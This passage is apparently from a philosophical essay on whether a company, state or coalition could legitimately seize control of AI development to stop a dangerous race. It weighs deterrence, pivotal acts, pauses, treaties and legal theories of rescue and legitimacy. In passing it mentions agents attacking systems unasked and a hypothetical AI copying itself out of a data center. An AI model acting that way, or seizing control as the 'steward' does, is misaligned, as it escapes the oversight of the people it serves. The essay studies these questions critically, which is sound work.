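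The lead Aschenbrenner wants doesn't exist either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 most of his technical predictions were holding up, but export controls had loosened and there was no coordinated coalition of democracies.

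Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect any bid for a monopoly to provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If the United States began a crash program to build superintelligence, China would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of their AI or lost it, so China would act before they finished. The paper proposes turning this reaction into a system of deterrence, in which each power makes it known that it will disable any project that threatens to dominate the others or escape control. It calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threatened response could range from covert sabotage to, as a last resort, an attack on a data center.

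The threat imposes much less on people than a takeover would, because the state making it does not govern anyone and demands only that its rivals not build one thing. If they believe the threat, the state never has to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues also think the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

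Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centers, so there would be less to threaten. If companies learned to protect themselves against sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at the wrong building because it had misjudged what was inside. The threat also works only if everyone already believes it. And states that wanted AI to help them prevail over rivals might build systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, since racing also risks nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater.

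Even a sound system of deterrence would threaten a steward's project, because from the outside the project would look exactly like the bid for dominance that other states had promised to stop.

The most drastic proposal tries to avoid this problem by leaving rivals no time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that permanently changes the situation, such as using an advanced AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If it worked, there would be no rival left to deter. But whoever attempted it would first need an AI powerful enough to do the job and safe enough to trust with it, and so would have to take the same risk it wanted to stop others from taking. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that the intention alone does damage, because a company that plans to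 shut down its competitors by force gives them and their governments reason to distrust it and to hurry. He would rather have institutions outside the company stop dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues at MIRI are now proposing a treaty.

Whether attempting a takeover reduces the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how often attempts fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A successful takeover would cut the risk to 2 percent, but half of all attempts fail and start a conflict that raises it to 20 percent. Attempting a takeover then carries an overall risk of 11 percent, which is worse than doing nothing. If three in four attempts succeeded, the overall risk would be 6.5 percent. The steward could then argue that an attempt was likely to help, but it would still have to show that nothing milder would work as well.

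### Slowing down voluntarily

The mildest alternative is for the companies to slow down voluntarily, as Amodei urged in September 2026. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Now, he believes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

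He proposes that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need their governments' help, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

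On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

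The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues while the training run waits (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five.

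Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so these measures clearly aren't enough. But they are one company's first steps. A steward that cited them as proof that voluntary restraint had failed would be comparing the weakest version of the alternative with the best version of its own plan. It would also have to consider the milder measures together, since several might achieve what none could alone.

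### National law

A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to competitors. A law that bound all companies in a country would remove that disadvantage among them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law for the United States. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit both the use of AI to build better AI and the general pace of progress. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power. Officials would have to make contested judgments, but he thinks that is better than letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

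Existing law does much less. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden observe in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not directly address the risk of human extinction. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill meant to address it. President Biden's executive order on AI was narrower, and President Trump revoked it. Lotz reports that by late 2026 American states had taken the lead in regulating AI, and that Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

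A law would also be coercive, but it would bind only a handful of companies in one line of work, so it is a milder way to restrain American companies than a takeover. The government that could enact it already exists, and its failure to act so far doesn't mean it can't. A steward whose main worry was China would have a better argument, since no American law can stop a Chinese company.

### Pause first, or keep the lead

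This is also where Amodei and Lifland disagree most. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He evidently thinks Anthropic could stop, so his doubt about feasibility must be about whether everyone else would.

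Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway. Even then, he would go as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

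Much of the disagreement depends on how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two is enough, the American companies' lead might cover most of that time. If it takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough and the United States needs an agreement with China, however unlikely one looks. Amodei's case seems weakest where he treats safe development as achievable but says little about how the world would get more time if it proved harder than he hopes. Lifland's case depends on a pause leading China to negotiate before it uses the pause to catch up. Neither position supports a takeover now. Even Lifland would try to slow China down only after negotiations had failed.

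### An agreement between states

One of the deals Lifland has in mind is the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some open models of 2025 exceeded several times over. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors.

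Scher and colleagues regret that the treaty would also restrict some research, but they consider this unavoidable. Better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without needing permission. Some discoveries bring larger gains, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

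Scher and colleagues argue against relying on less demanding measures. A shorter pause might lower the risk considerably, but nobody knows how long alignment will take. Tracking only new chips would leave existing ones unmonitored. Better defenses might come too late to stop some AI-enabled weapons. They concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think an unrestrained race creates a greater danger of authoritarian rule, since perhaps ten people or fewer might end up controlling a superintelligence.

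Hendrycks and colleagues consider voluntary moratoria hopeless, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and no state could be sure that its rivals had stopped. They say that states will break treaties that are not backed by force. Scher and colleagues partly agree, so their treaty relies on inspections and provides for sanctions and, if those fail, other action to disrupt a dangerous project. The treaty would therefore still coerce countries that stayed out, along with researchers and chip owners at home. But unlike a steward's rivals, its main targets would have agreed to the rules and would help run the system.

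The obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues admit is missing. They suggest starting by exchanging information and taking other steps to build confidence. The White House has already set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. As described so far, the compact would not halt anything, but its rules on disclosure and independent checks resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues recommend.

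### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Many critics think that states are in a prisoner's dilemma and would not keep such an agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that this isn't always true.

Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a winner that paused never does. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. A catastrophe gives both −C, and C can be larger than 1. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the technology makes the outcome.

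If two equally capable states both pause, with W at 1 and the paper's lower level of uncertainty, each has an even chance of a safe win and so an expected payoff of 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is greater than about 1.6. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be at least that bad will therefore pause as long as its rival does. But if the rival races, the state will pause only if C is greater than about 8.9.

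When C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it doesn't, which they call Trust. A fourth outcome, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

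The model does not include a steward, but it suggests where one might be needed. In Trust, each state needs a reliable way to see that the other has paused, which inspectors could provide without a takeover. In Preemption, a voluntary pause would collapse unless someone changed the payoffs. Sanctions might do that, and so might a promise to share the benefits of winning, which would reduce W. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. A steward that plans to dictate terms to the losers raises W and makes a pause harder to sustain. Force looks most useful in Subversion, because the leader's restraint does not restrain the laggard.

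We should not conclude much from the model alone. In it, a state that pauses can still win and will then have a perfectly safe superintelligence, so "pausing" is closer to taking full precautions than to stopping. Each state also chooses only once and behaves like a single person, without elections or lobbies. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they believe it is growing. They cite as evidence warnings from experts, opinion polls and government actions since 2023, including the Biden order that Trump revoked. Worried voters may in time make a government fear catastrophe more, but the model depends on what the government believes.

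### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI, whether or not it suits them. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse states from acting against serious or irreversible damage. It comes from environmental law, but treaties and courts have extended it to public health, and Druzin and colleagues think it now covers dangerous technology too. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats. The threat need not be close, since the UN Human Rights Committee has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. It can also come from a private company or cross a border.

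Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only permits them to. Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis object that AI regulation would sacrifice certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. They do not say what the regulations should contain, so their argument could support anything from compulsory testing to a complete halt.

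If Druzin and colleagues are right about governments' legal duty, a steward could compare negligent governments to a lifeguard who won't get into the water. But the duty falls on states and includes cooperating with one another. It also gives opponents of the race an alternative to coercion. Druzin and colleagues suggest taking governments to human rights tribunals, as climate campaigners have done.

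### How long to wait for the taxi

Suppose that Amy will die in an hour, the hospital is 20 minutes away, and a taxi may arrive in ten minutes. Beth should wait, because she can still take Cathy's car if the taxi doesn't come. After 40 minutes she can't wait any longer, even if the taxi might be about to arrive. To establish necessity, a rescuer has to show that waiting longer would make it too late for the harsher means, but she doesn't have to prove that the milder means will never work.

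With AI, nobody knows how much time there is to negotiate. A steward might also lose its power to intervene while it waited, for instance if it paused and a rival overtook it. These risks are a reason to prepare a fallback, as Lifland does, and to start negotiating early, but they are less clearly a reason to skip negotiations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft moratorium in 2023. The lack of a treaty since then is weak evidence that one is impossible, because for much of that time neither the United States nor China was worried enough to want one. But delay does make an agreement harder. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and secret facilities to become more likely, so a treaty that would work now might not work in five years.

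A rescuer also can't appeal to a necessity she created. If Beth sends the taxi away, she can't justify taking Cathy's car by saying there was no taxi. Someone else might still be entitled to act, because Amy would be in just as much danger. A company that lobbied against regulation, or a government that refused to negotiate, would have the same problem as Beth if it later claimed that only a takeover could save the world.

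Wellman's presumption of dominion places the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like the precautionary principle to require developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but they acknowledge that this reading lacks sufficient international support. Even if the principle did reverse the burden, a developer's failure to prove its AI safe would be a reason for that developer to stop, but it would not show that a particular steward had to take control.

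A steward would usually also be a developer, and would then have to meet the standard it set for others. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and calculations put the risk lower. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for a superintelligence. If a steward thinks a 10 percent risk from its rivals' AI is intolerable, it can't just assume that its own AI would be safer. Beth can borrow Cathy's car based on what she sees, because Cathy can get it back that evening. A steward that means to control the world's most powerful technology should have to produce evidence, which outsiders can check, that milder plans will fail and that its own plan will work.

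## Can someone with no authorization be the rescuer?

Suppose a steward produces this evidence, and outsiders who check it agree that milder plans will fail and that the steward's plan will probably work. The steward still has no vote, law or treaty behind it, but neither did Beth. Amy would have died if Beth had first looked for someone with the authority to borrow a car.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) accepts that people may act without authority in a crisis, even though he thinks no existing state has a right to rule. On his view, anyone may restrain a would-be rapist, and anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp it, though nobody aboard has a special right to decide such things. He thinks even the Nazi government, which had no right to rule and should not have existed, was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone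 would have been. This is a very generous starting point for a steward. If a dangerous AI were copying itself out of a data center and only a rival company's engineers could stop it, they could do so without first getting authorization.

But Simmons defends particular acts. Stopping one runaway AI doesn't entitle a company to decide who may build the next one, just as pushing the swimmer away doesn't make someone captain of the lifeboat. After the first emergency, most of a steward's work would be more like deciding who may build AI than stopping a runaway one.

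### Being useful is not enough

Simmons argues that showing states are worth having doesn't show that any particular state is legitimate. He calls a state legitimate if it has a right to rule a particular person and to be obeyed by her. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but that doesn't make you its customer. Likewise, a state acquires a right to rule someone only through its dealings with her, above all by getting her consent. Giving her benefits she didn't ask for is not enough. A general duty to promote justice doesn't establish that right either, because it would give her reason to support every just state, not only the one that claims the territory she lives in.

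By this reasoning, proving that the world needs a steward would not establish who the steward should be, just as a town's need for a fire brigade doesn't make the first resident to buy a fire engine its fire chief.

Followers of Kant would reply that people's rights cannot be secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one. Simmons answers that a state can keep order without everyone's participation, and that someone who respects her neighbors' rights but declines to join does them little harm. This answer is weaker for AI, since a single company that stayed out of a steward's scheme might cause a catastrophe. But that company would be endangering other people, and on Simmons's view anyone may resist that. The billions of people who build no AI endanger nobody by staying out. His view could therefore allow a steward to stop a reckless developer without giving the steward any right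 to rule everyone else.

Wellman replies differently, claiming only that a state is permitted to coerce. Simmons himself lists him among the writers who use this weaker idea. But a permission need not be exclusive. If two people can reach a drowning swimmer, both are permitted to dive in. Likewise, if one company is permitted to seize control of AI to save the world, an equally capable rival is permitted to try too, which could lead to a race between rescuers. A steward that wants to prevent this must explain why it should have the power and its rivals should not.

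### What Buchanan adds

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) defines political power as an attempt to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing laws in a territory. Like Wellman, he thinks someone can be justified in holding such power even if the people under it have not consented to it and do not owe the holder obedience. But he sets three conditions. The holder must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power. It must use means that respect those rights. And it must not have usurped power by wrongly removing a legitimate government.

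Buchanan begins with a duty that every person has. If you could prevent a stranger's murder by waving to a nearby police officer, at no burden or risk to yourself, but did nothing, you could hardly claim to regard the stranger as your equal just because you weren't the murderer. Treating people as equals therefore includes doing something to protect their rights, if the burden is not excessive. Since rights need institutions to protect them, everyone has a duty to help make such institutions available to all. Buchanan considers this a duty of justice, and he argues that nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling a duty of justice this basic when coercion is necessary. A government that coerces people for this purpose does not wrong them simply by coercing them. It could still wrong them in other ways, such as by torturing suspects, and the three conditions are meant to rule these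 out.

Buchanan notes that Wellman's argument has a similar structure but places no conditions on how a ruler came to power. It would therefore count a government as legitimate even if that government had unjustly overthrown a legitimate one. Wellman could answer that nobody needs to overthrow a working government to save people from lawlessness. That rules out the coup, but not the usurper's rule afterward. Once the old government is gone, the usurper may be the only one able to prevent chaos, and its coercion may then meet Wellman's conditions. A steward that had pushed aside every other institution able to control AI could defend itself in the same way. Buchanan's third condition blocks this defense. It could still allow the usurper to keep order, since anyone may stop a murder, but only until the rightful government could return.

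Many rulers might meet all three conditions, so Buchanan still has to explain why one of them should have power over people who are its equals. He answers that everyone should have an equal say in choosing who holds power and in deciding the most basic laws. He admits that this doesn't make power equal, because judges and police officers still have powers that others lack. He also admits that nobody has fully worked out what an equal say requires. But an election picks out one government and gives citizens a reason to comply with it rather than with an equally competent rival, because ignoring the result would show disregard for their fellow voters. Buchanan therefore requires democratic authorization wherever institutions make it possible.

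Sometimes the institutions needed for democratic authorization don't exist, because a state has collapsed or was never democratic. A ruler who meets the three conditions can then have what Buchanan calls minimal legitimacy. People should support efforts to build the institutions that would make full legitimacy possible. They may reasonably disagree about which ruler to support in the meantime, though one candidate may stand out because it already has the most support. But standing out is not enough if democratic authorization can probably be achieved without excessive risk to people's basic rights.

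That last qualification is the most useful part of Buchanan's theory for a steward, who could argue that there is not enough time to hold a vote. A steward could also challenge one of his assumptions. Buchanan mainly argues that democracies can protect everyone's basic interests, so people lose nothing by insisting on a vote. He considers it harder to show that an equal say is required even when it leaves people less well protected. If democracies would let an AI race kill everyone, the case for requiring their approval would be much weaker. But we can infer little from their slowness so far about what a legislature would do if it saw the evidence that had convinced the steward's outside reviewers. If a legislature saw that evidence and was not convinced, that would be some reason to doubt it.

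### A company, a state and a coalition

Buchanan's conditions can be applied to the most likely stewards of AI, though he wasn't writing about AI. A company has the weakest claim. If it is based in a democracy, a legislature that could authorize it already exists. If it overrides that legislature, it displaces a legitimate government, at least in the area it takes over, and is a usurper even if no soldiers enter the capital. If it lawfully builds the best AI and keeps it to itself, it avoids ruling anyone but doesn't end the race. It would do better to ask for legal powers. Buchanan says the people who run a prison use power the state has delegated to them, and a legislature could delegate the supervision of dangerous AI in much the same way.

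A democratic state has authorization, but only from its own people. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, and nobody else has a say in choosing its government. It could restrain its own companies with full legitimacy. If it dictated law to France or Japan, it would displace governments that their own people had chosen. China is a harder case, because its government is not democratic and Buchanan's ban on usurpation protects only legitimate governments. Whether the ban covers China's government would depend partly on how well that government protects basic rights. Even if the ban did not apply, American rule would not give Chinese citizens a say, so the United States could claim minimal legitimacy at most.

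A coalition could do better, though still imperfectly, because each democratic member could ask its own legislature to approve the plan. Governments that hold no free elections lack their citizens' authorization, so a treaty between the United States and China, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would not give Chinese citizens the equal say that Buchanan wants. People in countries outside the coalition would have no say at all. Since there is no world parliament, the coalition might claim minimal legitimacy over them if it respected their basic rights, displaced no legitimate government and worked to give them a voice. That legitimacy seems enough to justify shutting down a foreign data center that threatened everyone, if nothing milder would work, but it is much harder to see how it could justify governing the country where the data center is located.

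### Rules built into an AI

A steward that controlled the only advanced AI could govern a good deal of life without passing laws, by deciding what the AI would refuse to do.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the rules an AI follows. There would be less need to ask anyone else if experts could prove which rules were correct, but reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether moral questions have correct answers. Supporters of a democratic approach hope that giving everyone a say can justify rules that nobody can prove correct. One of their arguments is that the people who write the rules would otherwise be wrongly coercing everyone who uses the AI.

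Steingrüber and Baum think this argument depends on four claims: that an AI's rules can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts have no other way to prevent the wrong. They find difficulties with all four. Whether the first is true depends on what alternatives users have. In one of their examples, an AI assistant's built-in rules stop it from buying meat. A customer who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop herself, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if people could hardly shop without that assistant, its rules might well coerce her. Whoever wrote the rules would then be coercing her, with the AI as their instrument.

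A steward that had ended competing AI could not tell dissatisfied users to go elsewhere, as an ordinary AI company can, so it would find it much harder to deny that its rules were coercive.

A would-be rescuer might still deny that it needed a vote. Democratic procedures rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject, such as that all votes should count equally. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so few rules that someone has to add others. Experts could instead use a method designed for moral uncertainty, which weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be true and how much would be at stake if it were. As an invented example, suppose experts see a 20 percent chance that buying meat is a grave wrong, which they score as a loss of 10, and an 80 percent chance that it is harmless, in which case refusing to buy it is a loss of 1 for the customer. The expected loss is 2 from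 buying and 0.8 from refusing, so an AI assistant that follows this method refuses to buy meat for her. The calculation may be reasonable, but the customer has to live by a moral view that the experts themselves think is probably false. That seems hard to justify to her if she has no other assistant and nobody asked her opinion.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that, for at least some uses of AI, the best approach may combine expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies. A steward could follow part of this advice by controlling only the most dangerous systems and letting people choose among many weaker ones with different rules. The steward would still need to justify the limit on dangerous systems, but it would not impose its views about meat on everyone.

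### Too many rescuers

There is also a practical reason to distrust self-appointed rescuers. The one who most overestimates the danger is the most likely to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The problem gets worse as the number of people grows, even if they all want what is best and differ only in how they judge the action.

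If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action would help, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, nobody is selfish or unusually careless, and the action does as much harm as the typical size (one standard deviation) of a person's error in estimating its value. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that someone acts is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

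The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI companies read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap, and the risk would then rise more slowly with the number of companies. But overlap also makes their agreement less reassuring, because if four companies all trusted the same flawed forecast, their shared conclusion would be little better supported than one company's.

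The paper's historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium atoms might lead to a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues do not say that his original decision was wrong. But a company that takes drastic action because it fears what a rival is secretly building could easily make the same errors of judgment.

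They propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. People can begin by sharing their evidence. If that isn't possible, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if their estimate of its value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A group can also leave the decision to the law or to a majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism about the plan. So even someone who rejects Buchanan's ideas about equality has a reason to want authorization, because settling in advance who will decide keeps the decision from falling to whoever is most eager to act.

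Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among everyone able to take the action. They acknowledge that this leaves out the people the action would affect, and anyone who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because the action seemed like a bad idea. The second omission would be serious for AI. A vote among companies able to take control of the technology would exclude every company that had stayed out of the race because it thought the race was too dangerous.

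A steward could use part of the argument in their own favor, because the bias also affects anyone who can block a plan. If a treaty needs every government's approval, the government that most underestimates its value can block it. The steward could therefore fairly object to requiring unanimity, but not to a majority vote.

A more general objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their peers. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, a set of secret documents about the Vietnam War, presumably thought it best not to release them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this point. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the bias may have done some good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect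 for authority. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could correct for it, even without communicating.

These replies show that acting alone can be right, but they give little support to a takeover. Ellsberg released information and let others decide what to do about it, whereas a steward would make the decision for them, perhaps in a way they could never reverse.

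### The man who started the fire

Suppose a man burning leaves on a windy day sets fire to a neighbor's house, and the only hose within reach belongs to another neighbor, who is out. Surely the man may take it. The family inside is in as much danger as if lightning had started the fire, and it would be perverse to forbid a rescue by the person who most owes them one.

But his permission comes with conditions that a passer-by would not face. He must stop burning leaves. He should use his own resources to fight the fire, if he can, before taking anything from the neighbors. If someone else can handle the hose, he should give it to her, because he has given everyone a reason to doubt his judgment about fires. Afterward he must repair what he damaged, and he can't ask for a reward.

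A company that helped create an AI race is in a similar position. The people it endangered still need rescuing, and it may be the only one with the skill to help. But it would first have to stop adding to the danger. It might reply that its rivals would carry on without it, and that it must keep building advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. This is plausible, since fire researchers do light fires, but they light them where the flames can't spread and follow safety rules set by other people. The company should also be willing to lend its engineers to an independent body instead of insisting on running the rescue itself.

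A company that joined the race to make it safer is less blameworthy than one that joined to get rich. This may affect how much it owes afterward, but it matters less when deciding who should carry out the rescue. A man whose leaf fire has spread should hand over the hose even if he was burning the leaves as a favor to the neighborhood, because good intentions don't make him any better at judging the wind.

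Treating every rescuer as a suspect would be a mistake. Melkevik's *Against Samaritan Laws* describes a 2007 case in which a Nanjing court ordered a man who had helped an injured woman get to the hospital to pay 40 percent of her medical costs, reasoning that he would not have offered to help if he hadn't caused the injury. Melkevik calls this argument ludicrous, and as a general rule it is, because most people who help strangers did not hurt them. The inference that a rescuer helped cause the danger is stronger with AI, because few companies could take control of the most advanced systems without having helped build them. But a rule that disqualified everyone who had contributed to the race might leave no company able to help, so it makes more sense to let contributors help on stricter terms.

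### Managing someone else's affairs

Under European law, someone may look after another person's interests without a mandate but takes on duties by doing so. This doctrine comes from Roman law and is called *negotiorum gestio*, or the management of another's affairs. If your neighbor is abroad and water starts pouring from under her door, you might call a plumber. In German law, you would then be a voluntary agent and she would be the principal.

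The German Civil Code covers this in sections 677 to 687. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, section 677 requires the agent to act in the principal's interests, taking account of what she wants or would presumably want. Under section 681, he must notify her as soon as appropriate and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. He must also report on what he is doing, give an account of it afterward and hand over anything he gained from it.

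These rules fit Beth's dealings with Amy better than her dealings with Cathy. Beth is looking after Amy's affairs when she drives her to the hospital, but she isn't looking after Cathy's when she takes Cathy's car. A steward would be rescuing people and taking from people at the same time, and they would often be the same people. The rules could guide how it treated the people it was rescuing, but they would not settle what it could take from them.

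A steward could easily meet the first requirement in one respect, since nearly everyone presumably wants to survive, but it could not assume much more about what people want. Someone who is ill, for example, may want protection from a catastrophe and still want AI to develop quickly in the hope of a cure. The more the steward decided beyond preventing the catastrophe, the less it could claim to be doing what people wanted.

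A steward could also give notice. It might need secrecy for a few hours or days to keep a rival from stopping it, and the requirement to give notice "as soon as appropriate" seems to allow this. The requirement would not allow years of secrecy for commercial advantage.

Waiting for instructions would be much harder for the steward, because eight billion people can't give a single answer the way a neighbor can tell you over the phone which plumber to call. The steward could still put its next steps to legislatures or an international conference, and once the immediate danger had passed, it could not easily claim that waiting for their answer was unsafe. If it kept finding new reasons to delay consultation, it would be failing this requirement.

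A steward willing to account for its actions could keep records and let independent inspectors examine them, without publishing anything that would help someone build a dangerous AI. Handing over its gains would be a better test of its motives. Section 667 requires an agent to surrender whatever he obtains from the work. For a company, that could mean giving up the profits and market position it gained by shutting down its rivals. A company that called its takeover a rescue but kept those gains would look more like the agent in section 687, who knowingly treats another person's affairs as his own.

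The code is more lenient in emergencies, holding an agent who acts to ward off imminent danger to the principal responsible only for intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence. But if he should have realized that the principal didn't want him to take on the task, section 678 makes him liable for the resulting damage even if he was otherwise careful. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations (1911), someone who acts against a person's known wishes must pay even for accidents, unless those wishes were immoral or illegal or he can prove the accidents would have happened without him. A steward could promise to compensate people on these terms, but no company could pay for the damage if its own AI caused a global catastrophe.

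Section 679 of German law does let an agent disregard the principal's objection if the principal has a duty whose fulfillment is in the public interest and would not otherwise have fulfilled it in time. A steward might compare this to acting for governments that had neglected a duty to regulate AI, which Druzin and colleagues believe governments have. The comparison has some force against a government that refused to do anything. But section 679 doesn't cancel the agent's other duties, so the steward would still have to notify that government, account for what it had done, and let the government take over when it was ready to act.

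Between neighbors, these duties are binding because a court can enforce them. A steward with the world's most powerful AI might be able to ignore every court. To be bound in the same way, it would have to give others the means to enforce its duties, and do so before it took control, while they could still refuse to cooperate.

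## How much may be taken from those who are coerced?

Even a steward that had given others the means to hold it to its duties would have to take things from people. It might halt a company's training run, commandeer a university's chips or forbid a researcher to publish. Under the cost condition, it may not burden any of them unreasonably. Cathy's case looks easy partly because she loses only an afternoon's use of her car. A state takes far more from its citizens, and a steward might too.

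### Ruined shoes and burning buildings

Klosko objected in 2003 that people have duties of rescue only when rescue requires little sacrifice. Smith must wade in after a drowning child even if it ruins her expensive shoes, but she doesn't have to run into a burning building that might collapse. That would be heroic, and nobody may demand heroism. States, however, collect burdensome taxes and sometimes send people to fight and perhaps die. Klosko concludes that such a limited duty cannot explain why citizens must pay these taxes or fight.

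His objection concerns the duty to help, but a steward needs only permission to coerce, and that permission may extend to burdens that nobody has a duty to bear. Wellman also limits the burdens that coercion may impose, though, so he still has to explain how a state's heavy demands can be reasonable.

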